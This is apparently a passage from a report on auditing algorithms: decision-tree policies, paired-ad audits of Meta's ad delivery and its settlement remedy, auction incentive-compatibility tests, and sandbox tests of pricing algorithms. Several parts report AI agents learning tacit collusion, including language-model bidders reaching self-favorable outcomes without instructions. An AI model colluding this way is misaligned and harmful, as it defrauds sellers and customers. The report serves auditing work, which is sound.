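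A developer can also train a policy that people can read from the start. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (Marton, 2026) trains policies directly as decision trees, which choose an action through a series of yes-or-no questions. Many earlier methods trained a neural network and then approximated it with a tree, but the tree could behave quite differently from the network. On five standard control tasks, Marton's trees had about 50 nodes on average.

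In one task, an agent had to reach a goal while avoiding lava, and the positions of both never changed. The agent's decision tree showed that it had learned to follow the wall and not step into lava. Marton concluded that it had not learned the intended task. To confirm this, Marton moved the goal and the lava, and the agent got stuck. Marton calls this goal misgeneralization, but by Langosco and colleagues' standard it looks more like lost competence, because the agent did not effectively pursue some other goal. When Marton retrained the agent with the goal and lava in random places, it learned to recognize the goal and walk to it.

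A decision tree is the agent's complete policy, so reading it gives stronger evidence about the agent's rule than studying part of a neural network. The rule may still not correspond to any goal, and large trees are hard to read. If a company's existing controller is a neural network, training a tree for the same task would produce a new policy, which might not have the same faults.

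## Paired experiments on live ad delivery

Anyone can buy ads on a social network, so outside auditors can test its live ad system even though they cannot build a test environment for it. Researchers have done this to find out whether the system shows job, housing and college ads to some groups more than others when the advertiser did not ask it to. They run two nearly identical ads at the same time and compare who sees each one.

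### How a platform decides who sees an ad

An advertiser chooses an audience and a budget, but the budget usually covers only part of the audience, and the platform decides which part. Whenever someone in the audience opens Facebook or Instagram, Meta holds an auction among the ads competing for that person's attention. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula that ranks them:

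total value = bid × estimated action rate + quality score

The estimated action rate is the predicted chance that this person will do what the advertiser wants, such as click the ad. The quality score rates the ad's pictures and text. Most advertisers let Meta's software set the bid for each person, so Meta controls all three numbers, and the advertiser doesn't see them.

Suppose an ad for a warehouse job has a bid of $2 per click and a quality score of 0.01. The software predicts that 1.5% of men and 1% of women will click. The ad's total value is then 0.04 for men and 0.03 for women. If the best competing ad is worth 0.035 for everyone, every man sees the job ad and no woman does. Competing ads vary in practice, so the real skew would be smaller, but a modest difference in predicted clicks can still heavily skew who sees the ad.

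Nobody instructed the software to favor men, and it can do so without data on anyone's sex, because other data about people, such as the pages they visit, can stand in for it. Its predictions may also be accurate, in which case the software is doing well on its proxy, clicks. This is goal misspecification if the people responsible intended the ad to reach men and women alike.

### Running a pair of ads

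If 60% of the people who see a job ad are men, the platform's software may not be the cause. More men may have been online that day, or shops may have bid up the price of reaching women. In a 2019 study, *Discrimination through Optimization*, Muhammad Ali, Piotr Sapiezynski and colleagues controlled for these influences by running ads in pairs. Both ads have the same potential audience and the same competing advertisers, so those influences affect them equally, and the auditor looks only at the difference between them. The study found that Facebook skewed the delivery of job and housing ads by gender and race even when the advertiser targeted everyone equally.

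In 2021 Basileal Imana, Aleksandra Korolova and John Heidemann paired ads for jobs that required the same qualifications but came from employers with different proportions of men and women. Differences in qualification could not explain the skew they found, so a platform could not defend it by saying that it was showing jobs to the people qualified for them.

The same researchers then turned to colleges. Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2024), in *Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads*, followed these steps:

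1. Choose two ads that offer similar things but have historically attracted different groups. The researchers paired for-profit colleges, where 25% of students are Black, with public colleges, where 14% are. All the schools offered part-time online degrees and accepted about half of their applicants or more.
2. Make the ads look alike. Each showed a campus or a logo, with no faces, and the headlines differed only in the school's name.
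3. Build one audience for both ads. Meta does not let advertisers target by race or tell them the race of the people reached, but it does report their region. North Carolina's public voter records include race, so the researchers took 15,000 Black voters from one group of regions and 15,000 White voters from another. If Raleigh supplied only Black voters, they could count anyone who saw the ad there as Black.
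4. Run both ads for the same 24 hours, with the same $50 budget and the same goal of sending people to the school's website.
5. Count the people who saw each ad in each region, and test whether the Black share differs between the ads.
6. Repeat the experiment with the regions swapped, in case location affects delivery.

There were six experiments, covering three pairs of schools with two audiences for each pair. The for-profit college's ad reached a larger share of Black people in all six, and the difference was statistically significant in five.

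The researchers then ran the schools' own ads, which often showed students' faces. The skew grew, from 7 to 11 percentage points in one comparison between Strayer University and Colorado State University. The advertisers contributed to the increase, because the for-profit colleges' ads showed Black faces more often than White ones and the public colleges' ads did the reverse. The researchers also advertised three private universities that had faced legal scrutiny over their marketing or recruitment. Black people made up 52% of those who saw DeVry University's ad and 44% of those who saw Colorado State's. The skew was significant for two of the three pairs.

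Pairing rules out some explanations for a skew but not all of them:

| Possible explanation | Does the design rule it out? |
|---|---|
| More people from one group were online | Yes, because this affects both ads equally |
| Rival advertisers paid more to reach one group | Yes, for the same reason |
| Delivery varies by region | Largely, by swapping the regions |
| The pictures appeal to different groups | Only when the ads are neutral |
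| One group knows a school better or has family ties to it | No, though choosing non-elite, distant schools reduces the effect |
| Some people see both ads, so the two samples overlap | No, but a large audience makes this uncommon |

A skew in a well-designed pair shows that Meta's software treated the two ads differently by race, but not why. Imana and colleagues suspect that the software learned the skew from past patterns, because for-profit colleges have long aimed their marketing at minorities and the software uses the past behavior of similar people. The software might also be correctly predicting who will click today. Under the US legal doctrine of disparate impact, the cause matters less at first, because a large enough difference in outcomes shifts the burden to the platform to justify it.

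In Europe, the campaign group Global Witness ran test ads on Facebook using real listings from the job site Indeed, with neutral pictures and wording, and found that Facebook showed them selectively by sex. A lawyer for the women's rights group Bureau Clara Wichmann told Anadolu Ajansı, in *Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi*, that the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights has since found that Meta discriminates by sex in showing job ads.

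### How many people a test needs

Even if a platform treats two ads identically, chance will make their audiences differ a little. The usual test compares the gap with the size of gap that chance tends to produce:

z = (s₁ − s₂) / √[ s(1 − s)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) ]

Here s₁ and s₂ are the shares of each ad's audience that belong to the group of interest, n₁ and n₂ are the audience sizes, and s is the group's share of both audiences combined. In the education audit, a skew was significant if z was above 1.64, which chance alone would produce 5% of the time.

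Suppose each ad gets 10,000 impressions, meaning that the platform displays it 10,000 times. Women account for 55% of one ad's impressions and 50% of the other's. Then:

z = 0.05 / √(0.525 × 0.475 × 2/10,000) = 0.05 / 0.0071 ≈ 7.1

Chance would produce a gap this large less than once in a trillion tries. With 200 impressions per ad, the same percentages give:

z = 0.05 / √(0.525 × 0.475 × 2/200) = 0.05 / 0.050 ≈ 1.0

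Chance would produce that gap about 16% of the time, so the auditor has learned very little from the small test and cannot conclude that the platform is fair.

With about 540 people per ad, a measured gap of 5 points just reaches the z-score threshold of 1.64 for significance. But if the true skew is 5 points, the measured gap will fall below 5 about half the time, and the test will miss the skew. Catching a 5-point skew 80% of the time takes about 1,230 people per ad. Each ad in the education audit reached at least 1,500. Detecting a skew one-fifth as large takes 25 times as many people, so a 1-point skew would require about 31,000 per ad, which could cost $1,000 per ad at that audit's prices.

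The formula also assumes that observations are independent, and impressions often are not. If the 10,000 impressions went to 2,500 people who each saw the ad four times, the auditor has sampled only 2,500 people, and z is about 3.5 instead of 7.1. Imana and colleagues avoided this problem by counting people instead of impressions.

Running many tests also raises the chance of a false alarm. If a platform is fair, six independent tests at the 5% level have a 26% chance of producing at least one. The education audit corrected for this with Holm's method, which requires stronger evidence when there are more tests. The most significant of six results counts only if chance would produce a result at least that strong less than 0.83% of the time (5% divided by 6), the next only if chance would do so less than 1% of the time (5% divided by 5), and so on. All five significant results with neutral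 ads remained significant after the correction.

### When the auditor has to guess people's race

Only a few American states publish voter records that include race. Elsewhere auditors have to infer it, often with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which estimates the probability that a person belongs to each racial group from their surname and where they live. *Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2025) shows that errors in the inferred race can hide a real skew in ad delivery.

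Suppose an auditor labels half the audience Black and half White, and 80% of the labels in each half are correct. One ad's viewers are 55% Black and the other's are 50% Black. The auditor sees only the labels, so for the first ad:

measured Black share = 0.8 × 55% + 0.2 × 45% = 53%

The measured share for the second ad is still 50%, so the mistakes shrink the measured gap from 5 points to 3. With 1,000 people per ad, z falls from 2.2 to 1.3, and the difference is no longer statistically significant.

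An auditor can estimate the error rates using people whose race is on record, then calculate how those errors carry over from the targeted audience to the people who saw the ads. In simulations, Imana and colleagues found that this adjustment detected skews that the ordinary test missed when the sample or the skew was small. Without this adjustment, an auditor should treat a null result with particular caution.

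### The settlement with Meta

The paired audits led to legal action. The US housing department charged Facebook with discrimination in March 2019, and the Justice Department sued Meta on June 21, 2022, filing a settlement the same day. In the Justice Department's *Settlement Agreement* (2022), Meta denied wrongdoing but agreed to stop offering housing advertisers a tool that found people similar to their existing customers, and to build a Variance Reduction System (VRS) that would even out the delivery of housing ads by sex and estimated race. It also paid $115,054, the maximum penalty at the time. The Justice Department said it would continue the lawsuit if Meta could not show that it had changed delivery enough.

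The system compares the people who see an ad with its eligible audience, which consists of everyone who fits the advertiser's targeting and saw any ad on Meta's platforms in the past 30 days. Someone who saw 200 ads in that time counts twice as much as someone who saw 100. The variance is:

variance = ½ × sum over groups of | group's share of eligible audience − group's share of the ad's impressions |

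Suppose the eligible audience is 20% Black, 20% Hispanic, 50% White and 10% other, and an ad's impressions are 30%, 20%, 42% and 8%. The differences are 10, 0, 8 and 2 percentage points, which add up to 20. The variance is half of that, 10%, which is the share of impressions Meta would have to move from one group to another to match the eligible audience.

When an ad's variance is too high, the system multiplies the bid for each potential viewer by a number that makes the ad more or less likely to win. The software that chooses whether to make the ad more or less likely to win receives a summary of the person and the latest variance measurement, but not the person's race or sex. To measure variance, Meta takes sex from people's profiles and estimates race with BISG.

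The settlement sets coverage targets, which are the percentages of housing ads whose variance must stay within a limit. The table shows the targets and the results for May to August 2024.

| Trait and limit on variance | Ads with 300 or more impressions: target | Result | Ads with more than 1,000 impressions: target | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, 10% | 90.2% | 93.7% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex, 5% | 78.3% | 86.3% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
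| Estimated race, 10% | 80.1% | 83.8% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Estimated race, 5% | 56.8% | 64.0% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

These results come from Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024). Guidehouse is a consulting firm that Meta proposed and paid as independent reviewer, with the Justice Department's consent. It recalculated the variance of every ad and got exactly the same coverage as Meta on all eight measures.

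That agreement is weaker evidence than it may appear, because Guidehouse calculated from totals that Meta supplied for each ad. It had no records of individual viewers, so it checked Meta's sampling and race estimates on synthetic data it created. In that data, coverage changed with the BISG probability that Meta required to assign someone to a racial group. Guidehouse considered Meta's cutoff of 50% reasonable and in line with common practice. It had no information about costs and ran no ads, so it could confirm Meta's arithmetic but had little way to check the totals.

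### Testing the remedy from outside

Imana and colleagues found a way to switch the Variance Reduction System on and off. Meta applies it to any ad that the advertiser labels as a housing ad, and apparently accepts that label on ads for other things, so they ran pairs of identical ads, one with the label and one without. The ads were for a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and a financial service. They spent $20 on each ad and targeted audiences of 30,000 North Carolina voters balanced by race and sex. They ran 36 pairs, half to measure variance by race and half to measure it by sex.

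The system did what the settlement required. It reduced variance by race from above 10% to below 10% in all 18 pairs, and to below 5% in 15 of them. Variance by sex was usually low even without the system.

But the labeled ads reached 9.82% fewer people on average, and the cost of reaching 1,000 people rose by 12.02%. In four of six experiments with the hair-product ad, which Meta would otherwise show mainly to Black people and women, the ad reached fewer people in both groups being compared. Suppose an ad reaches 600 Black people and 400 White people, and the system changes this to 400 of each. If the eligible audience is evenly split, the variance falls to zero, even though 200 fewer Black people see the ad and the number of White people who see it stays the same.

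The researchers gave each copy of an ad a separate audience so that the two copies wouldn't compete for the same people. Rival advertisers may therefore have bid differently for the two audiences, a weakness the education audit did not have. The researchers repeated each experiment on three random audiences, so differences in bidding are unlikely to explain the whole pattern. They also had to estimate the makeup of the eligible audience, which they did by averaging the audiences of the labeled ads. This tends to make labeled ads look closer to the target than they are, but it doesn't affect the figures for reach and cost.

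The settlement's intended objective was fair access to housing opportunities, and its proxy was the share of ads with low variance. This proxy has all three faults described earlier. It measures the wrong quantity, because it counts impressions instead of people. An ad shown once each to 100 men and 100 times to one woman has no variance by sex if the eligible audience is evenly split. It also weights ads wrongly, because an ad with 1,000 impressions counts as much as one with a million. In a sample of 32,867 political ads, the largest 19% received 79% of all impressions. If housing ads are similar, Meta could exempt the largest ads and still meet the 81% target for race, though Imana and colleagues present this as a loophole, not as something Meta has done.

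The proxy is also too narrow because it leaves out how many people an ad reaches and the cost of reaching them. This is the fault their experiment caught in practice. Optimizing a system to reduce variance does nothing to preserve reach, and a reviewer who checks only variance will not see reach fall.

Balancing delivery did not have to reduce reach. The researchers also split a $20 budget into four $5 campaigns, one each for Black women, Black men, White women and White men. In the vast majority of comparisons, this reached more people in each group than a single $20 campaign with the Variance Reduction System. Most advertisers don't know the race of the people in their audience, so they could not do this themselves, but Meta could do it for them using the estimates it already makes. Equal budgets do not guarantee equal impressions, so the researchers offer this as evidence that better designs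 exist rather than as a finished solution.

They also tested Meta's voluntary extension of the system to job and credit ads. When they labeled the hair-product ad as a housing ad, 43 to 44% of its audience was Black. When they labeled it as a job or credit ad, the share was 55 to 60%, close to the 60 to 65% with no label. They tested only one ad on three audiences, but variance stayed above 10% each time. The settlement set no targets for job or credit ads.

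Austin (2023), writing as Meta's vice president of civil rights, says in *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* that the system makes an ad's actual audience more closely reflect its eligible one while protecting privacy, and that the reviewer confirmed that Meta met the agreed standards. The outside experiments support the claim about housing ads. Austin does not discuss reach or cost, but says that approaches to fairness in advertising are still evolving and that Meta could not wait for a consensus before acting.

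### After court oversight

When the two sides agreed on the targets in January 2023, the Justice Department said that Meta would remain under court oversight through June 27, 2026. There appears to be no public account of what happened on that date, whether an extension, a final report or an expiry. The settlement's four-year term would have expired unless someone extended it.

Public updates on the case had stopped well before then. The Justice Department's web page on the case, last updated in January 2025, lists five reports by Guidehouse, the latest from October 2024 and revised that December. In April 2025 an executive order published in the Federal Register (2025) directed all federal agencies to "deprioritize enforcement" of rules against disparate impact. The order makes it less likely that the government sought an extension, but does not show what the government decided.

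It is also unclear whether Meta still runs the system. ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes to companies' policy pages, recorded changes to only two sentences of Meta's page on special ad categories between June 28 and August 1, 2026. The rules on that page govern how advertisers label their ads, so Meta could keep them while changing how it delivers the ads.

An outside auditor could test whether the system still works with another paired experiment. If it does, an ad for a hair product and an ad for golf should reach audiences with nearly the same proportion of Black people when both carry the housing label, because the system steers both toward the same eligible audience. Because the ads are different, they can share one eligible audience, which avoids the weakness of the 2025 experiment. If the audiences they reach differ as much with the label as without it, Meta has probably switched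 the system off or weakened it.

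## Testing ad auctions and automated bidders

Paired experiments show who sees an ad, but not whether the advertiser paid a fair price for it. The price can be unfair because the auctioneer's software doesn't follow the announced rules, which usually costs advertisers money. An auditor can test for this by changing one bidder's bids and tracking what that bidder pays. The price can also be unfair because bidding programs have learned to keep their bids low, which costs the websites that sell the space. To test for that, an auditor changes the auction and tracks how the programs' bids change.

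### How an auction sets the price

In a first-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays its own bid. In a second-price auction, the winner pays the second-highest bid instead. The seller can also set a reserve price, the least it will accept. The winner of a second-price auction then pays the reserve or the second-highest bid, whichever is higher.

Suppose an ad slot is worth 10 to a bidder and its only rival bids 6. In a second-price auction, the bidder can bid 10, pay 6 and gain 4. Bidding 7 would also gain 4, and bidding 5 would lose the slot. In a first-price auction, bidding 10 gains nothing, while bidding 6.01 gains 3.99, so the bidder does best by bidding just above what it expects its rival to bid.

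An auction is incentive compatible if bidding the true value is always a bidder's best policy. A second-price auction with a fixed reserve has this property, but a first-price auction does not. This isn't a flaw if the auctioneer discloses the format, because bidders can adjust their bids. Testing for incentive compatibility is useful for catching an auctioneer that announces a second-price auction but runs something else.

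### A reserve price that follows the bidder

An auctioneer could secretly set each bidder's reserve at 80% of its usual bid. The rival still bids 6 and the slot is still worth 10.

| Usual bid | Secret reserve | Price paid | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 8 | 2 |
| 9 | 7.20 | 7.20 | 2.80 |
| 7.50 | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| 5 | 4 | Loses | 0 |

The honest bidder gains half as much as one that consistently bids 7.50. But a bidder that tries 7.50 only once loses the slot, because its reserve is still 8, and learns to go back to bidding 10. To get the larger gain, it has to keep bidding low until the reserve comes down.

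Google researchers Sébastien Lahaie, Andrés Muñoz Medina, Balasubramanian Sivan and Sergei Vassilvitskii studied this problem in *Testing Incentive Compatibility in Display Ad Auctions* (2018). They found that several obvious experiments fail. For example, a bidder that values each ad slot at 10 might bid 10 in a random half of the auctions and 7.50 in the rest. If the auctioneer bases the reserve on the average bid, 8.75, the reserve is 7 in both halves. The bidder then pays 7 and gains 3 whichever bid it makes, so it sees no difference between the halves. The bidder needs to group its bids the same way the auctioneer does when setting reserves. If the auctioneer calculates a separate reserve for each website, for instance, the bidder can lower its bids on some websites and keep them the same on others.

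Adding a fixed amount to every bid can also give misleading results. Suppose a bidder without rivals bids 2 half the time and 5 half the time. The seller's best reserve is 5, which earns 2.50 on average, whereas a reserve of 2 earns 2. If the bidder adds 2 to each bid, the bids rise to 4 and 7, but the best reserve falls to 4, because that earns 4 and a reserve of 7 earns only 3.50. Multiplying every bid by the same factor avoids this, since the best reserve then rises in proportion.

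In 2019 Yuan Deng and Lahaie divided the test into two parts. The first checks whether truthful bidding is best within each auction, and the second checks whether the gain from bidding truthfully today depends on past bids. In the example, bidding 10 today gains 4 after a month of bidding 7.50, but only 2 after a month of bidding 10, so the auction fails the second part.

### Measuring the gain from bidding less

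If g(b) is the chance of winning with bid b, p(b) is the average payment and v is the value of the slot, the bidder's average gain is:

u(v, b) = g(b) × v − p(b)

*Online Learning for Measuring Incentive Compatibility in Ad Auctions* (2019) applies this formula to a "test bidder" that takes part in many auctions a day. The paper measures regret, which here is the gain from the best possible bid minus the gain from a truthful one. With the secret reserve, regret is 4 − 2 = 2. An auditor who does not know what an ad is worth can still record g and p at each bid and calculate regret for any value of v.

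The paper assumes that the rules in every auction come from the same unknown distribution. This assumption is reasonable for a large market with stable rules, but it fails if the reserve price reacts to the test bids. The auditor would then have to keep each bid fixed until the reserve price settles before recording anything.

In *A Data-Driven Metric of Incentive Compatibility* (2020), Deng, Lahaie, Vahab Mirrokni and Song Zuo proposed a score that needs only small changes to bids. In essence, for a small fraction α, it is:

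score = 1 + [gain from bidding (1 + α)v − gain from bidding (1 − α)v] / (2α × average value won by bidding v)

The numerator is zero if shading the bid brings no advantage over raising it. Suppose the slot is worth 10, the rival's bid is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 20, and α is 10%. A truthful bidder wins half the time, so the average value won is 5 and the denominator is 1.

| Auction | Average gain, bidding 9 | Average gain, bidding 11 | Score |
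|---|---|---|---|
| Second-price | 2.475 | 2.475 | 1 |
| Second-price, with a reserve at 80% of the usual bid | 1.179 | 0.539 | 0.36 |
| First-price | 0.45 | −0.55 | 0 |

An advertiser that was promised a second-price auction but measures a score of 0.36 has good reason to ask how the auctioneer sets the reserve price. The score does not identify the cause, because an auctioneer that charged the winner's own bid in 64% of auctions and the second-highest bid in the rest would produce the same score.

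Advertisers who let the platform's software set their bids cannot easily run this test, because any change in their costs could come from either the auction or the software.

### Testing an auction in a sandbox

In 1981, the economist Roger Myerson proved that, with a single slot, truthful bidding is best if raising a bid never turns a win into a loss and the winner pays the lowest bid that would have won. An auditor with a working copy of the auction can test both conditions by setting everyone's bids. The secret reserve meets the first condition but fails the second, because a habitual bid of 6 is enough to win, while the honest bidder pays 8.

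Some tests check only the first condition. *On Designing a Two-stage Auction for Online Advertising* (2021) describes an auction in which a fast model first selects the ads that may compete. The test multiplied each ad's bid by ten factors from 0.2 to 2 and checked that an ad that qualified at one bid also qualified at every higher one. It covered up to a million ad-auction pairs in each dataset, but it did not check prices, so it could not have detected overcharging.

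Checking every combination of bids is impractical, since even 30 bidders who can each bid only high or low produce more than a billion. In *On testing the incentive compatibility of single-parameter allocation mechanisms*, Milionis and Pires (2026) therefore aim only to distinguish an incentive-compatible auction from one that would need changes to at least a share ε of its outcomes to become so. Their basic test picks a bidder at random, fixes everyone else's bids at random, and compares what the bidder gets at two bids. If the higher bid gets less, the auction fails. The number of trials grows roughly as n/ε, where n is the number of bidders. For 30 bidders and ε of 1%, n/ε is 3,000, though the full number also depends on constants and logarithmic factors.

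They prove that no test can do much better, even one that chooses each trial in light of earlier results. They also give tests that check prices, one of which needs about as few trials but can take far more computing time. None of these tests ever fails an honest auction. However, ε counts all combinations of bids equally, so an auctioneer could cheat on a few combinations that are very common in practice and still pass. The method also assumes that the same bids always produce the same result. An auctioneer that adjusts reserves to past bids would break this assumption unless the sandbox included that history.

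### What Google's auctions did

Milionis and Pires cite the US Justice Department's 2023 lawsuit against Google as a reason to develop such tests. In April 2025 Judge Leonie Brinkema ruled in that case that Google had illegally monopolized the markets for the ad server that websites use to manage their ad space, often called DFP, and for AdX, the exchange that auctions the space. Montoya (2026) writes in *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech*, a commentary critical of Google, that the judge also found that Google had unlawfully tied the two products together and had used policies called First Look, Last Look and Unified Pricing Rules to favor its own business.

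A test of truthful bidding would have missed most of these policies, because they harmed competition between exchanges without necessarily breaking an auction's announced rules. First Look gave AdX a chance to buy an ad slot before other exchanges could compete for it. Unified Pricing Rules, which Google itself announced, stopped websites from setting a higher reserve price for AdX than for its rivals.

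Last Look let AdX see the best bid from rival exchanges before it settled its own. A website could have tested for this with a paired experiment, sending a bid of 10 through AdX in some auctions and through a rival exchange in others, each time against a competing bid of 6. If the bid cost a little over 6 on AdX but 10 on the rival exchange, AdX had an advantage that the rival lacked.

Texas and other states, in a separate lawsuit filed in 2020, describe two other programs that more closely resemble the secret reserve. They allege that under one, Reserve Price Optimization, Google used advertisers' past bids to set individual reserves in what it presented as a second-price auction. An advertiser could have tested for that by scaling its bids on some websites for several weeks.

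The states' other allegation, about a program called Bernanke, would have been much harder to test. Suppose two advertisers bid 10 and 8 through Google's buying tool, and an outside bidder offers 5. Leaving aside fees, the website should receive 8. The states allege that Google withheld the bid of 8 from the exchange, so the website received 5. The winning advertiser still paid 8, and Google put the difference into a pool that raised its advertisers' bids in other auctions. Because the advertiser paid the correct second price, changing its bid would have revealed nothing odd. A tester would have had to compare what the advertiser paid with what the website received, for example by running a website and two advertising accounts at once. The details came from Google's internal documents.

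Google has called the states' complaint inaccurate. In the 2025 ruling, Judge Brinkema rejected the claim that Google also monopolized a market for advertisers' buying tools. Google said it would appeal the parts it lost, and said websites choose its tools because they are simple, affordable and effective.

The plaintiffs wanted Google to sell AdX and DFP. In a brief on remedies, the Department of Justice called AdX and the "Final Auction Logic", the part of DFP that chooses between bids, the "chief weapons" of Google's unlawful campaign. It also sought data-sharing and close monitoring. *DOJ loses AdX divestiture bid as Brinkema accepts behavioral remedies* (Rijo, 2026) reports that on September 2, 2026, Judge Brinkema did not order Google to sell AdX or publish DFP's auction code, and set a 30-day deadline for the final judgment. TechSpot's *A judge ruled Google broke antitrust law* reports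 that she considered a breakup "neither realistic nor needed" and chose to restrict Google's conduct instead. The European Commission, by contrast, considers the sale of part of Google's services the only way to fix the same conduct, according to *A US court says Google keeps its ad exchange* (Constantin, 2026).

Publishing the code would have let outsiders check how DFP picks a winner. Without the code, websites and advertisers that want to verify the new rules for themselves must still infer them from bids and prices.

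### Bidding programs that learn to bid low

An auction that follows its rules can still produce low prices if the bidders learn to keep their bids low. In *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design*, Banchio and Skrzypacz (2022) had two Q-learning programs compete repeatedly for an item worth 1 to each. The programs could choose any of 19 bids from 0.05 to 0.95. Each kept one table entry per bid and no record of past auctions. The researchers ran each auction format 1,000 times, with a million auctions per run.

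In theory, bids should reach 0.95 in both first-price and second-price auctions, because a bidder can always gain by slightly outbidding a rival that offers less. Bids did reach that level in the second-price auctions, and the seller earned 0.95 on average, but in the first-price auctions the seller earned only 0.24.

Banchio and Skrzypacz explain the difference by what happens after one program outbids the other. Suppose both bid 0.30 in a first-price auction, so each wins half the time and gains 0.35 on average. One tries 0.35, wins every time and gains 0.65. The other keeps losing, experiments, and eventually bids 0.35 as well. Each now gains only 0.325 on average, less than the 0.35 they gained at 0.30, and their table entries for 0.30 still reflect those higher gains, so both eventually return to it. In a second-price auction, the program that outbids its rival pays the rival's bid,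 so bidding 0.90 is just as profitable as bidding 0.35, and nothing pulls the program back toward low bids.

The researchers tested this explanation against others. Limiting the programs to small steps did not remove the difference between the formats. It should have if programs bid low in first-price auctions because better bids are hard to find by random jumps. Second-price bidders that started at 0.40 went back up to 0.95 with enough experimentation, which they should not have done if they bid high only because they never discovered low bids. When the researchers gave the programs an artificial push toward lower bids, bids fell below the competitive level in second-price auctions too.

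Further changes to the first-price auction had these effects:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Programs learn the lowest bid that would have won | Bids rise to about 0.90 |
| Reserve price of 0.20 | Bids shift upward, but many stay low |
| Third learning program | Low bids are harder to sustain, but return if the programs give future rewards more weight |
| Extra bidder that bids at random | Bids are mostly 0.60 or 0.65, above the 0.50 that would earn the two programs most |
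| Programs never stop experimenting | Bids keep moving among several low values |

The information in the first row works because a program can use it to update every entry in its table, including those for bids it did not make. When both programs have moved to 0.35, each can calculate that a bid of 0.30 would have won nothing. It then lowers the entry for 0.30, which makes it less likely to return to that bid. Google began giving bidders this information in 2019, when it switched an important set of its auctions from second-price to first-price. Banchio and Skrzypacz regard that choice as support for their finding, but because Google changed the format and the information together, their effects on bids can't be separated. Banchio and Skrzypacz also warn that the information could backfire with programs that remember past bids, which might use it to take turns winning.

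The low bids have been called tacit collusion, but it is less clear whether they are collusion in the strict sense. A program with no memory of past auctions cannot detect that its rival has broken a pattern and punish it. If it matches the rival's higher bid, it does so only because its old bid now loses. An auditor could examine this with a deviation test, forcing one program to bid more for a while and recording how the other responds.

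### How far the result carries over

The experiment used two identical programs with identical, fixed values, and later work suggests this setup may have affected the result. *Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions* (2023) attributes the low revenue to specific implementations of symmetric Q-learning. Its simulations covered a wider range of learning algorithms and found no systematic departure from competitive bidding. Q-learning's results depended on its settings and starting values, and the low bids disappeared when a Q-learning program faced a different kind of algorithm.

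The same paper offers another reason for low revenue in first-price auctions. Many advertisers want a high return on each dollar rather than the largest total profit. Paying 5 for an item worth 10 returns 100% on the money spent, while paying 8 returns 25%. Software with that goal has a reason to bid low even if it has learned nothing about its rivals. Bids in market data would look much the same in either case, and statistical screens for rigged procurement bids have the same problem.

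*Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024) repeated the two-bidder first-price auction with language models in place of Q-learning programs. After each round, the models received the result and the lowest bid that would have won. The paper reports that the models reached outcomes favorable to themselves without instructions to collude, which extends its main finding to these auctions. Revealing the winning bid may therefore protect sellers from simple Q-learning programs but not from every kind of bidder.

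An auditor who tests a bidding program by itself is likely to miss the problem. Banchio and Skrzypacz's programs were very good at finding the most profitable reply to a rival that never changed its bid, so each would have passed an individual test. The auditor should run the program against copies of itself, then switch the auction from first-price to second-price, reveal the winning bids, and replace one copy with a different algorithm. If bids are low only when copies compete with each other, the danger depends on how many competing advertisers use the same software. In online advertising, a large share could, because the companies that run the auctions also supply popular bidding tools.

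## Testing pricing algorithms for collusion in a sandbox

Two pricing programs can drift up to high prices, but this counts as collusion only if a seller that undercut its rival would be punished for it. Price records may not show whether it would, because no punishment occurs if neither seller undercuts. In a sandbox, an auditor can force one program to undercut the other and see how the other responds. Researchers have mostly tried this in one simulated market, and they disagree about what the results mean.

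### The standard market

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, created a market with two Q-learning sellers. Their products are similar but not identical, and each unit costs 1 to supply. In every period, both sellers set their prices at the same time. The first seller's sales are:

q₁ = e^(4(2 − p₁)) / [ e^(4(2 − p₁)) + e^(4(2 − p₂)) + 1 ]

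Here p₁ and p₂ are the two prices, and the 1 at the end represents customers who buy from neither seller. The first seller's profit is (p₁ − 1) × q₁. Each seller earns 0.223 per period at the competitive price of about 1.473, and 0.337 at the monopoly price of about 1.925.

The sellers choose from 15 evenly spaced prices between 1.43 and 1.97. Each bases its price only on the pair of prices from the previous period, which gives 15 × 15 = 225 situations and a Q-table with 3,375 entries. Profit in the next period counts for 95% as much as profit now (γ = 0.95). The sellers begin by choosing prices at random and gradually stop experimenting. Calvano and colleagues trained 1,000 pairs of sellers and treated learning as finished when, for both sellers, the price with the highest Q-value had not changed in any situation for 100,000 periods.

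A collusion index shows where the resulting prices lie between the competitive level (0) and the monopoly level (1):

index on prices = (average price − 1.473) / (1.925 − 1.473)

An average price of 1.775 gives a price index of 0.302/0.452, or about 0.67. Each seller earns 0.322 at that price, so the same index computed on profits is about 0.87. The profit index is higher because profit rises quickly just above the competitive price and levels off near the monopoly price. Calvano and colleagues' pairs averaged 0.85 on profits, and a later replication averaged 0.67 on prices, so the two sets of sellers behaved similarly.

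Calvano and colleagues also trained sellers with no memory, which therefore could not punish rivals. These sellers ended up only slightly above the competitive level, as did sellers that gave little weight to future profits. With that weight, γ, at 0.35, the profit index fell to 0.16. High prices appeared mainly when sellers could punish each other and gave future profits enough weight for punishment to deter them.

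### Forcing one seller to undercut

The deviation test checks for punishment directly. It has four steps:

1. Let the pair settle on its usual prices and switch learning off. Suppose both sellers charge 1.78.
2. For one period, force one seller to charge whatever would earn it the most in that period, which here is about 1.62. The rival cannot react yet, so it still charges 1.78.
3. Let both sellers follow their own learned policies again, and record their prices until they settle.
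4. Add up the cheater's profits, counting later ones for less, and compare the total with what it would have earned without the cut.

When pairs started at 1.78, the rival responded by cutting its price to about 1.54 on average. The algorithm that had deviated, now following its own policy again, charged slightly more than that. Prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven periods.

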